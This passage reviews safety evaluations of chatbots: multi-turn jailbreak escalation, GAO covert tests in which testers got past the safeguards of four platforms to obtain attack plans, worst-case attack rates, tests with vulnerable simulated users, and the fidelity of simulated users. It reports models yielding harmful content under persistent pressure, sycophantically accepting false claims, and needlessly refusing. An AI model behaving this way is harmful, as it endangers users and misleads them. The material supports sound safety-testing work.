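| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 15% | 62% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 0% | 48% | 64% |

At worst, only 15% of replies were safe. Between two thirds and three quarters of each increase in the failure rate had happened by the sixth reply. A test of six to ten turns would have caught most of the rise but still understated the final failure rate.

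Extra chances to fail can't explain these increases, because each percentage counts one reply per conversation. The share of conversations with any failure must be at least as high as the highest figure in each row, and is probably higher. But the conversation history and the user's wording changed together, and Salmani and Lewis say they cannot separate the effects of the two.

Salmani and Lewis did find one sign that conversation history matters. After roughly 15 to 20 turns, the judge rated about half or more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the models' replies continued to get worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. But they point out that a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful goal. They also acknowledge that a long hostile conversation may make the judge quicker to call a late reply unsafe. No human reviewers checked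 the judge's labels.

The figures also can't be used to rank the three models, because each model played both sides of its own conversations, so a more capable model also faced a more capable attacker. The study's thousands of conversations start from only two opening requests. They show fairly precisely what happens with those two, but almost nothing about how common the pattern is across other harmful requests. Salmani and Lewis present the study as proof that the decline can happen.

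### Four covert tests of finished products

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had human testers covertly test chatbots as the public uses them, with their filters in place. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the four most used platforms at the time: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. With expert advice, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each.

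In under 12 hours on each of the four platforms, GAO obtained information it judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. It checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Its prompts set off the platform's safeguards in every test, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but GAO got around them each time with common techniques. The platforms had extra layers of protection that were missing from Cisco's tests, but these did not stop a determined tester.

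Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that each chatbot refused at first. If so, a single-turn test with the same opening requests would have recorded no failures, whereas all four chatbots failed in GAO's longer testing. One platform locked GAO's account, but only after providing the information.

A rate is much harder to estimate from these results. GAO tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). At the 95% confidence level, one success in one test is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5% for that platform. If the four tests were a random sample of attempts by similar attackers, four successes would put the overall rate above about 47%. But GAO picked two scenarios instead of sampling attempts at random, and its investigators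 continued after the platforms refused.

The tests also can't be used to rank the platforms. Random assignment prevented GAO from deliberately giving one company an easier scenario, but with only one test per platform, a difference in results could come from the platform, the scenario or luck. GAO has not disclosed which platform produced which result. The tests don't show how often an ordinary user would receive such information, or how many people with bad intentions would have the skill and patience to get it.

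The companies objected that GAO had no control group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms assembled it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The objection is fair as it applies to how much the chatbots would help an attacker, since measuring that requires a comparison with people who don't use one, but it has little bearing on whether the safeguards worked. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, which has different moderation rules. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the tests.

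A test needs repeated attempts to produce a useful rate. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests from November and December 2025 that simulated users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses. Perplexity gave it in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases. These figures apply only to the chosen scenarios, but they allow a comparison between chatbots, which GAO's four tests do not.

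### When a worst-case rate is the right figure

A worst-case rate is the success rate of the most effective available attack within a stated number of attempts. It is the right figure to use when one success could do great harm and the attacker can keep trying. Chang and colleagues note that an attacker can resend or reword a prompt until something works, and they advise organizations to plan for worst-case conditions.

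An average failure rate over all attempts is badly misleading when an attacker can keep trying. If each independent try has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who automates 5,000 tries has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends the account after 20 tries and the attacker can't open another, the chance is only 2%. The number of attempts in a test should therefore match what the product allows. It should be very large for an open-weight model, because an attacker can run the model privately, where nobody can suspend the account or add a filter later.

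An average over strategies is also too low, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. In the open-weight study, Gemma 3 1B's rate was 25.86% overall and 32.56% for the most effective strategy. An attacker who could try all five strategies on each goal would succeed at least that often, and possibly much more often. Some of the difference between 25.86% and 32.56% may be luck, since the highest of five measured rates tends to be an overestimate. A tester can check this by rerunning the most effective strategy on new goals.

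A single verified success is enough to show that an attack works, but a low failure rate can't show that no attack will. Even a worst-case rate can be too low, because it covers only the attacks the tester thought of, and a better attacker may succeed where all of those failed.

GAO's results matter for policy even though they give no usable rate. Testers got past the safeguards of all four leading products within a day, which is important for laws meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans to hold hearings on AI risks after the new Congress takes over in January (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

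Worst-case rates are much less useful for minor harms. Someone who spends an hour trying to make a chatbot swear will probably succeed, and it hardly matters. Worst-case rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. A school choosing a chatbot for homework help would learn more from tests with ordinary students, including how often the chatbot refuses harmless questions, since a model could get an excellent worst-case score by refusing almost everything.

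## Tests with ordinary and vulnerable users and what they found

Most people who use chatbots aren't trying to make them fail. In several tests without a hostile user, models still did worse in conversation than on a single prompt, but the effect was less consistent than with hostile users. Later turns sometimes corrected a mistake in the first reply.

Researchers use "non-adversarial" loosely, to mean that the user has a harmless aim, avoids known jailbreak techniques, or only resembles a real person. The simulated patients in TAF-MED were not trying to make the model misbehave, but they kept asking for medicine after a refusal, as an attacker would. Interpreting such a study therefore requires knowing what the user was told to do, especially after the model refuses. In the tests below, the users range from programmers who want working code to characters with psychosis whose instructions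 include provoking a failure.

### Programmers who want working code

Programmers often revise their requests, and software can check the resulting code automatically. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned each of 792 programming tasks into three conversations of three turns each. The user adds features step by step in the first (expansion), changes the requirements in the second (editing), and asks for tidier code in the third (refactoring). A language model wrote the user's messages in advance, and the researchers corrected the faulty ones by hand.

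The same correctness and security tests apply to all four versions, because the finished program has to do the same job however the user asked for it. One task is a function that runs system commands, which is dangerous if an outsider can insert an extra command. Only the final result counts, so there are no extra chances to fail during the conversations.

Rawal and colleagues tested 32 models and report that the share of programs that were both correct and secure was 20% to 27% lower in conversation than on single prompts, even for the leading models. These appear to be relative falls, because GPT-5's share went from 51.4% to an average of 39.7%, a drop of 11.7 points or 23%.

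| How the user asked GPT-5 | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 51.4% | 10.9% | 37.7% |
| Expansion | 34.9% | 11.9% | 53.2% |
| Editing | 40.0% | 14.1% | 45.9% |
| Refactoring | 44.3% | 10.5% | 45.2% |

Most of this is lost ability to write correct programs. Averaged over the three kinds of conversation, GPT-5's rate of incorrect programs rose by about 10 percentage points, while its rate of programs that worked but were insecure rose by only about one. Claude Opus 4 showed the same pattern.

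Developers usually keep only code that works, though, and GPT-5's working code did become less secure. Of its working programs, 17.5% were insecure after a single prompt and 23.4% after a conversation. This increase may reflect lost ability too, since a model that loses track of the requirements can omit checks on user input. The tasks GPT-5 could still solve in conversation may also have been ones where insecure code is more common.

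Rawal and colleagues found that input length alone could not explain the decline, and they attributed it to the difficulty of combining requirements that change from turn to turn. Their scoring may have added to the decline in the expansion conversations, because they joined the code from all three turns before testing it, and a leftover piece from an early turn could break the program. With the open-source coding assistant Aider, GPT-5 scored 53.0% on single prompts and 25.7% on expansion, which is worse than without it.

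The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher on both versions. Still, scores fell more clearly here than in DailySafe, where spreading an everyday task over several turns had no consistent effect on safety.

### Users who explain a harmless purpose

A single-prompt test can also make a model look needlessly restrictive, because it ends before the user can add context. For example, a model might reasonably refuse to explain how to impersonate a public figure on social media, but it could explain how parody accounts work if the user then said they were taking a marketing course.

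*Useless but Safe?* takes 398 requests that look harmful, gives each a harmless purpose, and lists the information that a person with that purpose would need. The 14 models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of this information in their first reply, and about 25% to 72% when the first prompt stated the purpose. Much of the shortfall therefore arose because the original prompt didn't state the purpose.

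The simulated users then continued the conversation, which lasted two to six turns in total. When they explained themselves, the models supplied 37.0% to 75.2% of the needed information over the whole conversation. When they only objected, reworded the request or said things like "I see", the models supplied 15.3% to 49.6%. Compared with the model's average reply, replies to a user who explained the purpose contained 16.4 points more of the needed information, and replies to a user who argued with the refusal contained 7.1 points less.

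The explanations also made the models less safe. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful content, and a conversation counted as a violation if any reply scored 4 or more. All 14 models had more violations in these conversations than on the first reply. The extra turns alone would produce some increase. As with TAF-MED, the middle column below shows the most that repetition alone could account for, assuming that the conversations were split evenly among the five lengths.

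| Model | Violations on first reply | Ceiling for repetition | Violations in conversations with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 28% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.8% | 27% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 16% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 53% | 51.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.5% | 17% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 9.4% | 32% | 65.0% |

Six of the 14 models, including GPT-5.4, clearly exceeded their ceilings. Conversations without an explanation gave the models just as many chances to fail, but for every model, the worst reply was less harmful on average than in conversations with an explanation. What the user said therefore mattered, as well as how long the conversation lasted.

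These violations may not all be mistakes, since the simulated users were honest and their purposes came from a data set that people had checked. But an attacker can type the same explanation, and the model can't verify it, so developers have to decide how far to trust it. The trade-off between supplying information and avoiding violations is much better for some models than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied about 30 points more of the needed information, and its violations rose by 4.3 points. Qwen3-Next supplied 45 points more, but its violations rose by 55.6 points.

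Once users explained themselves, conversations that began with a flat refusal were about as harmful, judged by their worst reply, as those that began with a helpful answer. A model that refuses the first prompt can therefore look both safer and less useful than it turns out to be.

### Mistaken users who argue back

Some users pressure a model without meaning harm, because they believe something false and keep insisting on it. Researchers at the University of Arizona studied this in a paper in *Scientific Reports*. They repeated false statements to seven models over long conversations and separately tested how the models responded to increasingly argumentative prompts.

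According to the university's own account, University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026), GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the seven models to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so their results would depend heavily on whether a test graded every reply or only the last.

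DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret its answers. Its ranking may reflect the scoring more than the model. The models are also old, and the university gives no error rate for the same statements made only once, so its figures don't measure a gap between single prompts and conversations.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered only 27.32% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, when a user kept arguing for wrong answers. This problem differs from the failures in the programming test, because a model that answers correctly at turn 1 and drops the answer at turn 3 probably still has the knowledge.

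Conversation can also correct errors. Four of the Arizona models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, fixed their mistakes every time the researchers gave them a second chance. But a model that backed down whenever a user questioned it could also get a perfect score, so a good test would question correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Training models on examples of both misleading arguments and valid corrections seems to help. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, this way. The model's accuracy under misleading persuasion in safety contexts rose from 4.21% to 76.54%, and it also became more receptive to corrections.

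### Teenagers in scripted conversations

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between single-prompt and conversation scores. Its benchmark has 715 single prompts and 100 four-turn conversations about risks to Chinese teenagers. A language model drafted the prompts and conversations, including all the user's messages, and researchers reviewed them.

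In one conversation, a teenager wants a livestreamer to notice them and feels they must send more gifts whenever they drop in the fan rankings. At turn 3, they admit to borrowing money from a classmate and secretly using family money. At turn 4, they say the stream starts again tonight and they still want to send gifts. This last message would cause much less concern on its own.

The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 13 models. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so single-prompt scores probably help predict conversation scores, but they could help a little or a lot. The benchmark also can't show how much a conversation changes a model's failure rate, because its single prompts and conversations use different scenarios. All the models are open-weight and come from families that are now old.

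A judge model scored the conversations from −2 to 2, where a negative score meant the chatbot had made the risk worse. Scores were negative in 70% of the conversations where the teenager built up a relationship with the chatbot and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy, and in 61.5% of those where the teenager referred back to earlier risky content indirectly, for instance with a pronoun. Appeals to loyalty probably work through social pressure. Missing what a pronoun refers to looks more like a loss of ability, which a general test of conversation skills might catch.

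Single prompts also revealed serious weaknesses. On prompts about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person, 79% of replies had negative scores, and even the model that did best on single prompts did badly. A conversation test that left out this topic would not have revealed the problem, however many turns it had.

All these rates are probably too high. When a person scored 150 of the results, the judge gave the same score in 110 cases and a harsher one in 38 of the other 40. The rates also don't estimate how often ordinary teenagers get bad advice, because every scenario contains a risk. In some scenarios, the user takes information meant for protection and uses it against someone else.

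### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and protections for users aged 13 to 17. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested teen accounts before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total, and rated the product an unacceptable risk, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by its Youth AI Safety Institute.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers posing as 13-year-olds then recorded what help ChatGPT offered.

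| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

More than a quarter of the replies after the launch offered no hotline, professional or medical resource. But ChatGPT did not generally provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It mostly failed by leaving out help, so a benchmark that checks only for harmful content would have passed many of these replies. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of the institute's 30 prompts about ADHD, though none of them called for one.

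The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen features may not have caused the differences. The fall from 77% to 74% is also small enough to be chance. The institute gives no separate rates for isolated prompts and for conversations, so its figures can't show whether ChatGPT got worse over several turns.

Before the launch, virtually every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check on whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. Such questions earn little credit in a single-turn test because nobody answers them, but in a real conversation the user's answer could help the chatbot judge how urgent the situation is.

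The institute also ran longer conversations to find out when ChatGPT alerts a parent. Testers played four teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, for between five minutes and an hour, and received no alerts. Some of these characters also used an attacker's tactics. A 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself asked how to do it, then said the question was for a school project, and then that it was about cooking.

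The institute received four alerts on accounts with weeks of crisis prompts behind them, and concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, though four alerts are weak evidence for this. OpenAI also told the institute that a parent's account must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some test accounts had been linked for less time. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, so the missing alerts remain a concern, but the test doesn't establish what triggers an alert. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work.

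In one exchange, a tester told ChatGPT that they hadn't slept for three days, were hearing voices and were receiving secret messages, then said they had been joking and asked it to forget this. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended speaking to an adult. A single-prompt test could not have found this failure, because the user has to reveal something first and then take it back.

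### Vulnerable characters told to seek failures

Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 simulated characters for SIM-VAIL's 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each character has one of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, which are to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, justify avoiding something, become a constant companion, play down symptoms or glorify suffering.

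The characters were also instructed to seek a safety failure, but did so indirectly. One depressed character, for instance, presented giving up on work, relationships and self-care as rational, and tried to win the chatbot's support without admitting to wanting permission. The instructions ruled out direct requests for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so the pressure was subtler than in most jailbreaks.

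The replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. They worsened fastest for characters with mania and psychosis, who also had the worst scores overall, and more gradually for the rest. An algorithm sorted the conversations into four groups. Some stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some worsened soon after the first turn and stayed that way, and some worsened and then recovered. Four groups fitted the data only slightly better than three or five, so they are a convenient summary and may not be distinct types.

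The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so the rise probably was not caused by the judge scoring more harshly as a conversation went on. But it could miss harm that is only apparent from the earlier messages.

The rule for ending a conversation could also have exaggerated the rise. The simulated user could stop as soon as the chatbot failed, so many conversations may have ended on an unusually bad reply. To check, Weilnhammer and colleagues continued 766 conversations to the full ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points on the ten-point scale, and 83.5% of the conversations did not move between the four groups, so the stopping rule probably had little influence.

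The psychologically healthy characters' lower scores don't mean there was no risk, so Weilnhammer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the risks were specific to vulnerable users. The same reply can also deserve a lower score when the user is healthy. Agreeing that someone has special insight can be harmless flattery, but it is dangerous if that person believes strangers are sending them signals. The chatbots may therefore have behaved more similarly towards the two groups than the scores suggest.

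Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Grok 4 had the worst average score of the nine chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best at 1.02, where 1 means no concerning behaviour, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the users, and another Claude model graded the conversations. When GPT-5 was used for both tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That is still better than the other chatbots' original scores, but Weilnhammer and colleagues did not retest those eight in this way, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead is less certain than the original scores suggest.

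### How far the scores agree with doctors

To check the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges from the conversations. The judge's ratings correlated with the doctors' at 0.49, about as well as two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated with each other (0.41).

Neither correlation is high, and the doctors may have disagreed partly because few of them had specialist training. Ten gave a specialty, and none was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team rated whole conversations, and those ratings matched the judge's much more closely. Ratings from two judge models made by different companies matched even more closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Agreement between judge models is therefore weak evidence that doctors would agree with them.

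The comparison with the doctors also removed differences in how strict each doctor was. It tests whether the judge and the doctors rank replies similarly, but provides little evidence about whether a 7 from the judge is as serious as a 7 from a doctor. Anyone who turns SIM-VAIL's scores into a failure rate would need to check the cut-off separately.

Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the researchers. Copilot was not among the nine chatbots tested.

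### What rewriting one message shows about cause

A rise over ten turns could come from the user's messages, the chatbot's own earlier replies, or both. Weilnhammer and colleagues separated these causes in about 500 conversations that had gone wrong. In each, they found the first reply that scored 7 or more and changed one message.

In one experiment, researchers wrote calmer versions of the user messages that came just before bad replies, then had the chatbots answer both versions. The answers to the calmer messages were much safer. This shows that the chatbots reacted strongly to the user's latest message, which is not surprising, since a calmer message is easier to answer well.

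The other experiment replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, which is a better test of the conversation's own effect. The simulated user, still instructed to seek a failure, wrote a new message in response to each version. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were 0.41 points lower on average after the safer reply, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading. A chatbot's mistake therefore made later mistakes somewhat worse.

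Rewriting the user's message made about four times as much difference to the next reply as replacing the chatbot's earlier answer, judging by the published test statistics and allowing for how much the results varied between conversations. Both experiments used only conversations that had already gone wrong, and Weilnhammer and colleagues left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because only two of its conversations qualified. If the user's wording causes most of the rise, people who are not choosing their messages to provoke a failure may see a much smaller rise.

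## How well simulated users stand in for real people

In most of the conversation tests described so far, a language model wrote the user's messages. SIM-VAIL showed that chatbots react strongly to the wording of those messages, so failure rates measured with simulated users may be wrong for real people if the two write differently.

### How testers build a simulated user

A simulated user is usually an ordinary chat model with written instructions. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots give in to users who are wrong. Each of its 500 scenarios gives the simulator a profile (who the user is and what has happened to them), a plan (which arguments or pressure to use in each message) and a texting style. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses the chatbot to justify manipulating test data. The simulator reads each reply before writing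 its next message, and the chatbot never sees the simulator's instructions.

The tester also needs a rule for when to end the conversation. Every *FIGS* conversation ends after five turns. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) required its simulators to continue for at least four turns, then let them end the conversation at any point up to a limit of ten.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) calls tests with real users the gold standard but notes that they are expensive and argues that simulators can be an effective substitute. It would also be unethical to expose a suicidal person to a chatbot to find out whether it makes them worse, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses simulated clients partly to avoid such harm.

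Simulators also allow experiments that are impossible with people, because a real person can't have the same conversation twice. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots, based on scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting the limit or pushing back.

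### The same tasks with 451 people

The closest comparisons between simulated users and people come from customer service. In τ-bench, a widely used set of tasks, an AI agent helps a simulated customer change a flight or return an order, and a program then checks the company's database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 of these tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent each time.

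The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. When general-purpose models played the customer, most produced a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. With the most favourable simulator, the measured failure rate was therefore 22.2% instead of 36.4%, which is nearly 40% too low.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers being too easy to deal with. The simulated customers were more polite than real people, varied less from one to another, and blamed the agent less. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, whereas a real one would just ask for help with a return.

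Zhou and colleagues compared how often people and simulators did particular things, such as sending short messages or being polite. If a simulator does something at rate M and people do it at rate H, the simulator's score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), so equal rates score 100. About 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 47.6.

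The User-Sim Index averages six scores for how well simulated users stand in for real people. Four cover communication style, information given, clarification and reactions to errors, and each of these is an average of narrower scores. The fifth compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that models and people gave to the same conversations. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

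The behaviour scores use average rates, so they can miss a lack of variety. If half of all customers are polite in every message and the other half never are, a simulator that is polite in half of its messages gets a perfect score for politeness, even though no customer behaves that way.

In a small trial, better instructions did not make a simulated user a better stand-in for real people overall. Zhou and colleagues added their findings to GPT-5-mini's instructions and had it play the user in 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with real people.

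The people in this study were also role-playing. Someone trying to recover their own money might be more persistent than a paid participant, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than the study found.

### Results that depend on who is asking

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 τ-bench shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But most readers would take a nine-point gap between two agents to mean that one was better.

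They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. They had sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels, according to whether the agent succeeded in none, one, two, three, four or all of five runs with a simulated customer. Their calibration error is the gap between success rates with people and with simulated users at each level, ignoring its direction, averaged over the levels with more weight on those that people completed more often. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

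| Participants | Agent's success rate with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Because of how the tasks were chosen, the success rate with simulated users averages exactly 50% across the six levels. That average was about right for young speakers of Standard American English (SAE), but nine percentage points too high for young speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with SAE speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, although there were only 22 people in the AAVE group. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be chance.

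The calibration errors are probably too high for every group. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five simulated runs, so some tasks in the hardest level were easier than they looked. This may explain part of the agent's 30.8% success rate with Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user. The problem affects comparisons between groups less, because all the groups had the same tasks.

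Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated users and 62.2% of those with people, often because the user misunderstood something or followed only part of the task. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would have underestimated how often real users' mistakes cause a conversation to fail.

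A simulator can produce roughly the right failure rate for the wrong reasons. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should also reproduce which kinds of conversation fail and how. In its comparison, different measures of quality favoured different simulators, so a single fidelity score is not enough to choose one.

### Comparing the whole spread of behaviour

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared real and simulated users on more than their average habits. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a new assistant. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. Software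 then sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

Comparing each group's share of real and simulated conversations shows what a simulator leaves out. If a group contains 3% of the real conversations and 0.1% of the simulated ones, the simulator mostly misses the behaviour in that group. If the shares are reversed, the simulator produces behaviour that is rare among people.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence combines the differences across all the groups by comparing the real shares P and the simulated shares Q with their average M. The formula is ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over the groups. Identical distributions score 0. Two sets of real coding conversations scored 0.028 against each other, while the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246 against real users. For writing, the real sets scored 0.020 and the best simulator scored 0.411.

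When simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced those who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It did not reproduce terse and commanding users, and it added too many greetings, thanks and goodbyes.

Some of this gap may arise because the simulated users talked to a newer model than the real users did, and real people might have thanked that model more too. But Zhou and colleagues found the same excess politeness in simulated users when they and real people used the same agent, so the newer model is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

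Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from travel to mental health. Simulated users gave much more praise and did less to test how the chatbot handles missing information. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on instructions alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. The mismatch also varied in size by subject, so a simulator that works for travel planning may not work for health.

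### What carries over to safety tests

These studies mostly measured whether an agent finished a task or whether simulated users behaved like real ones. No published study appears to have run the same safety test with human and simulated users and compared the failure rates. The closest is an experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,298 people in Britain assessed ten medical scenarios using a chatbot or their usual sources. They had to decide what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible.

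When given the full scenarios, the three chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

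Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulated patients also chose the right level of care more often than people did (57.3% against about 43%). Worse, their results hardly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of 30 pairings of a scenario and a chatbot, the simulated patients chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none.

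The chatbots date from 2024, and a user's wrong answer doesn't always mean the chatbot's reply was unsafe, since a person may ignore good advice. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to assume that simulated patients will find the dangerous conversations, because it involved health advice and the simulated patients made the chatbots look much safer than they were.

A simulator that makes a customer-service agent's success rate 14 points too high won't necessarily make a safety failure rate 14 points too low. The behavioural differences between simulated and real users probably carry over to safety tests, because patience, clarity and persistence can all affect whether a chatbot gives a harmful reply. Safety results are probably also sensitive to the choice of simulator, which safety testers rarely report.

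*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used simulated users to measure how often chatbots act like humans, for instance by expressing empathy. In a separate study with 1,101 people, these measurements predicted how human the chatbots seemed. Simulated users may be adequate for testing behaviour that a chatbot shows with almost everyone, but less reliable for failures that depend on an unusual user.

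### Which way the error goes

Mock and colleagues provide the best evidence that an overly compliant simulator would miss safety failures. They scored responses on 22 criteria. When the simulated teenager pushed back on a limit instead of accepting it, failures rose by 11.8 percentage points for diagnosing a mental illness, 9.7 points for giving individual medication advice and 11.9 points for helping with substance misuse. When the teenager declined outside help, failures to discourage emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points.

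Some of the increase probably comes from repetition, because teenagers who push back ask again. But real teenagers repeat themselves too, so a simulator that never does will give too low a failure rate. If pushback raises the failure rate on mental-health diagnosis by 11.8 points, and real teenagers push back on 60% of a chatbot's limits while simulated ones push back on 20%, the simulated test would understate that rate by 0.4 × 11.8, or about 4.7 points, in conversations where the chatbot set a limit.

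Simulators that explain too much can also make a chatbot look safer, since danger is easier to recognize when the user states it outright. This effect may be smaller, because in Mock and colleagues' test, how much the simulated teenager revealed changed the failure rates less than pushing back or declining help did. The chatbots in these results had no extra instructions. When Mock and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and how to protect them, the effect of declining help on emotional dependence shrank to 1.6 points.

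However, simulated users overstate failure rates when the tester instructs them to look for failures. A SIM-VAIL character keeps steering towards a harmful reply for up to ten turns, and few real users do that. Pulipaka and colleagues also made their test harder by writing two versions of each scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed only one, keeping that one. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but their failure rates are too high for ordinary users.

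In the same test, a simulated user might seek failures more often than real people do and also stay calmer and clearer than a real person in a crisis. The first difference would tend to raise the measured failure rate and the second to lower it, so the rate could be too high or too low. Running more conversations would not show which.

### Realistic conversations and representative users

Testers usually check a simulator by asking experts whether its messages seem real. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior doctors judged that 93.8% of simulated patients' messages could plausibly have come from a patient in a general practice. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026) found that people struggled to tell simulated patients' replies from real ones, and identified the simulated replies correctly less often than they would have by guessing.

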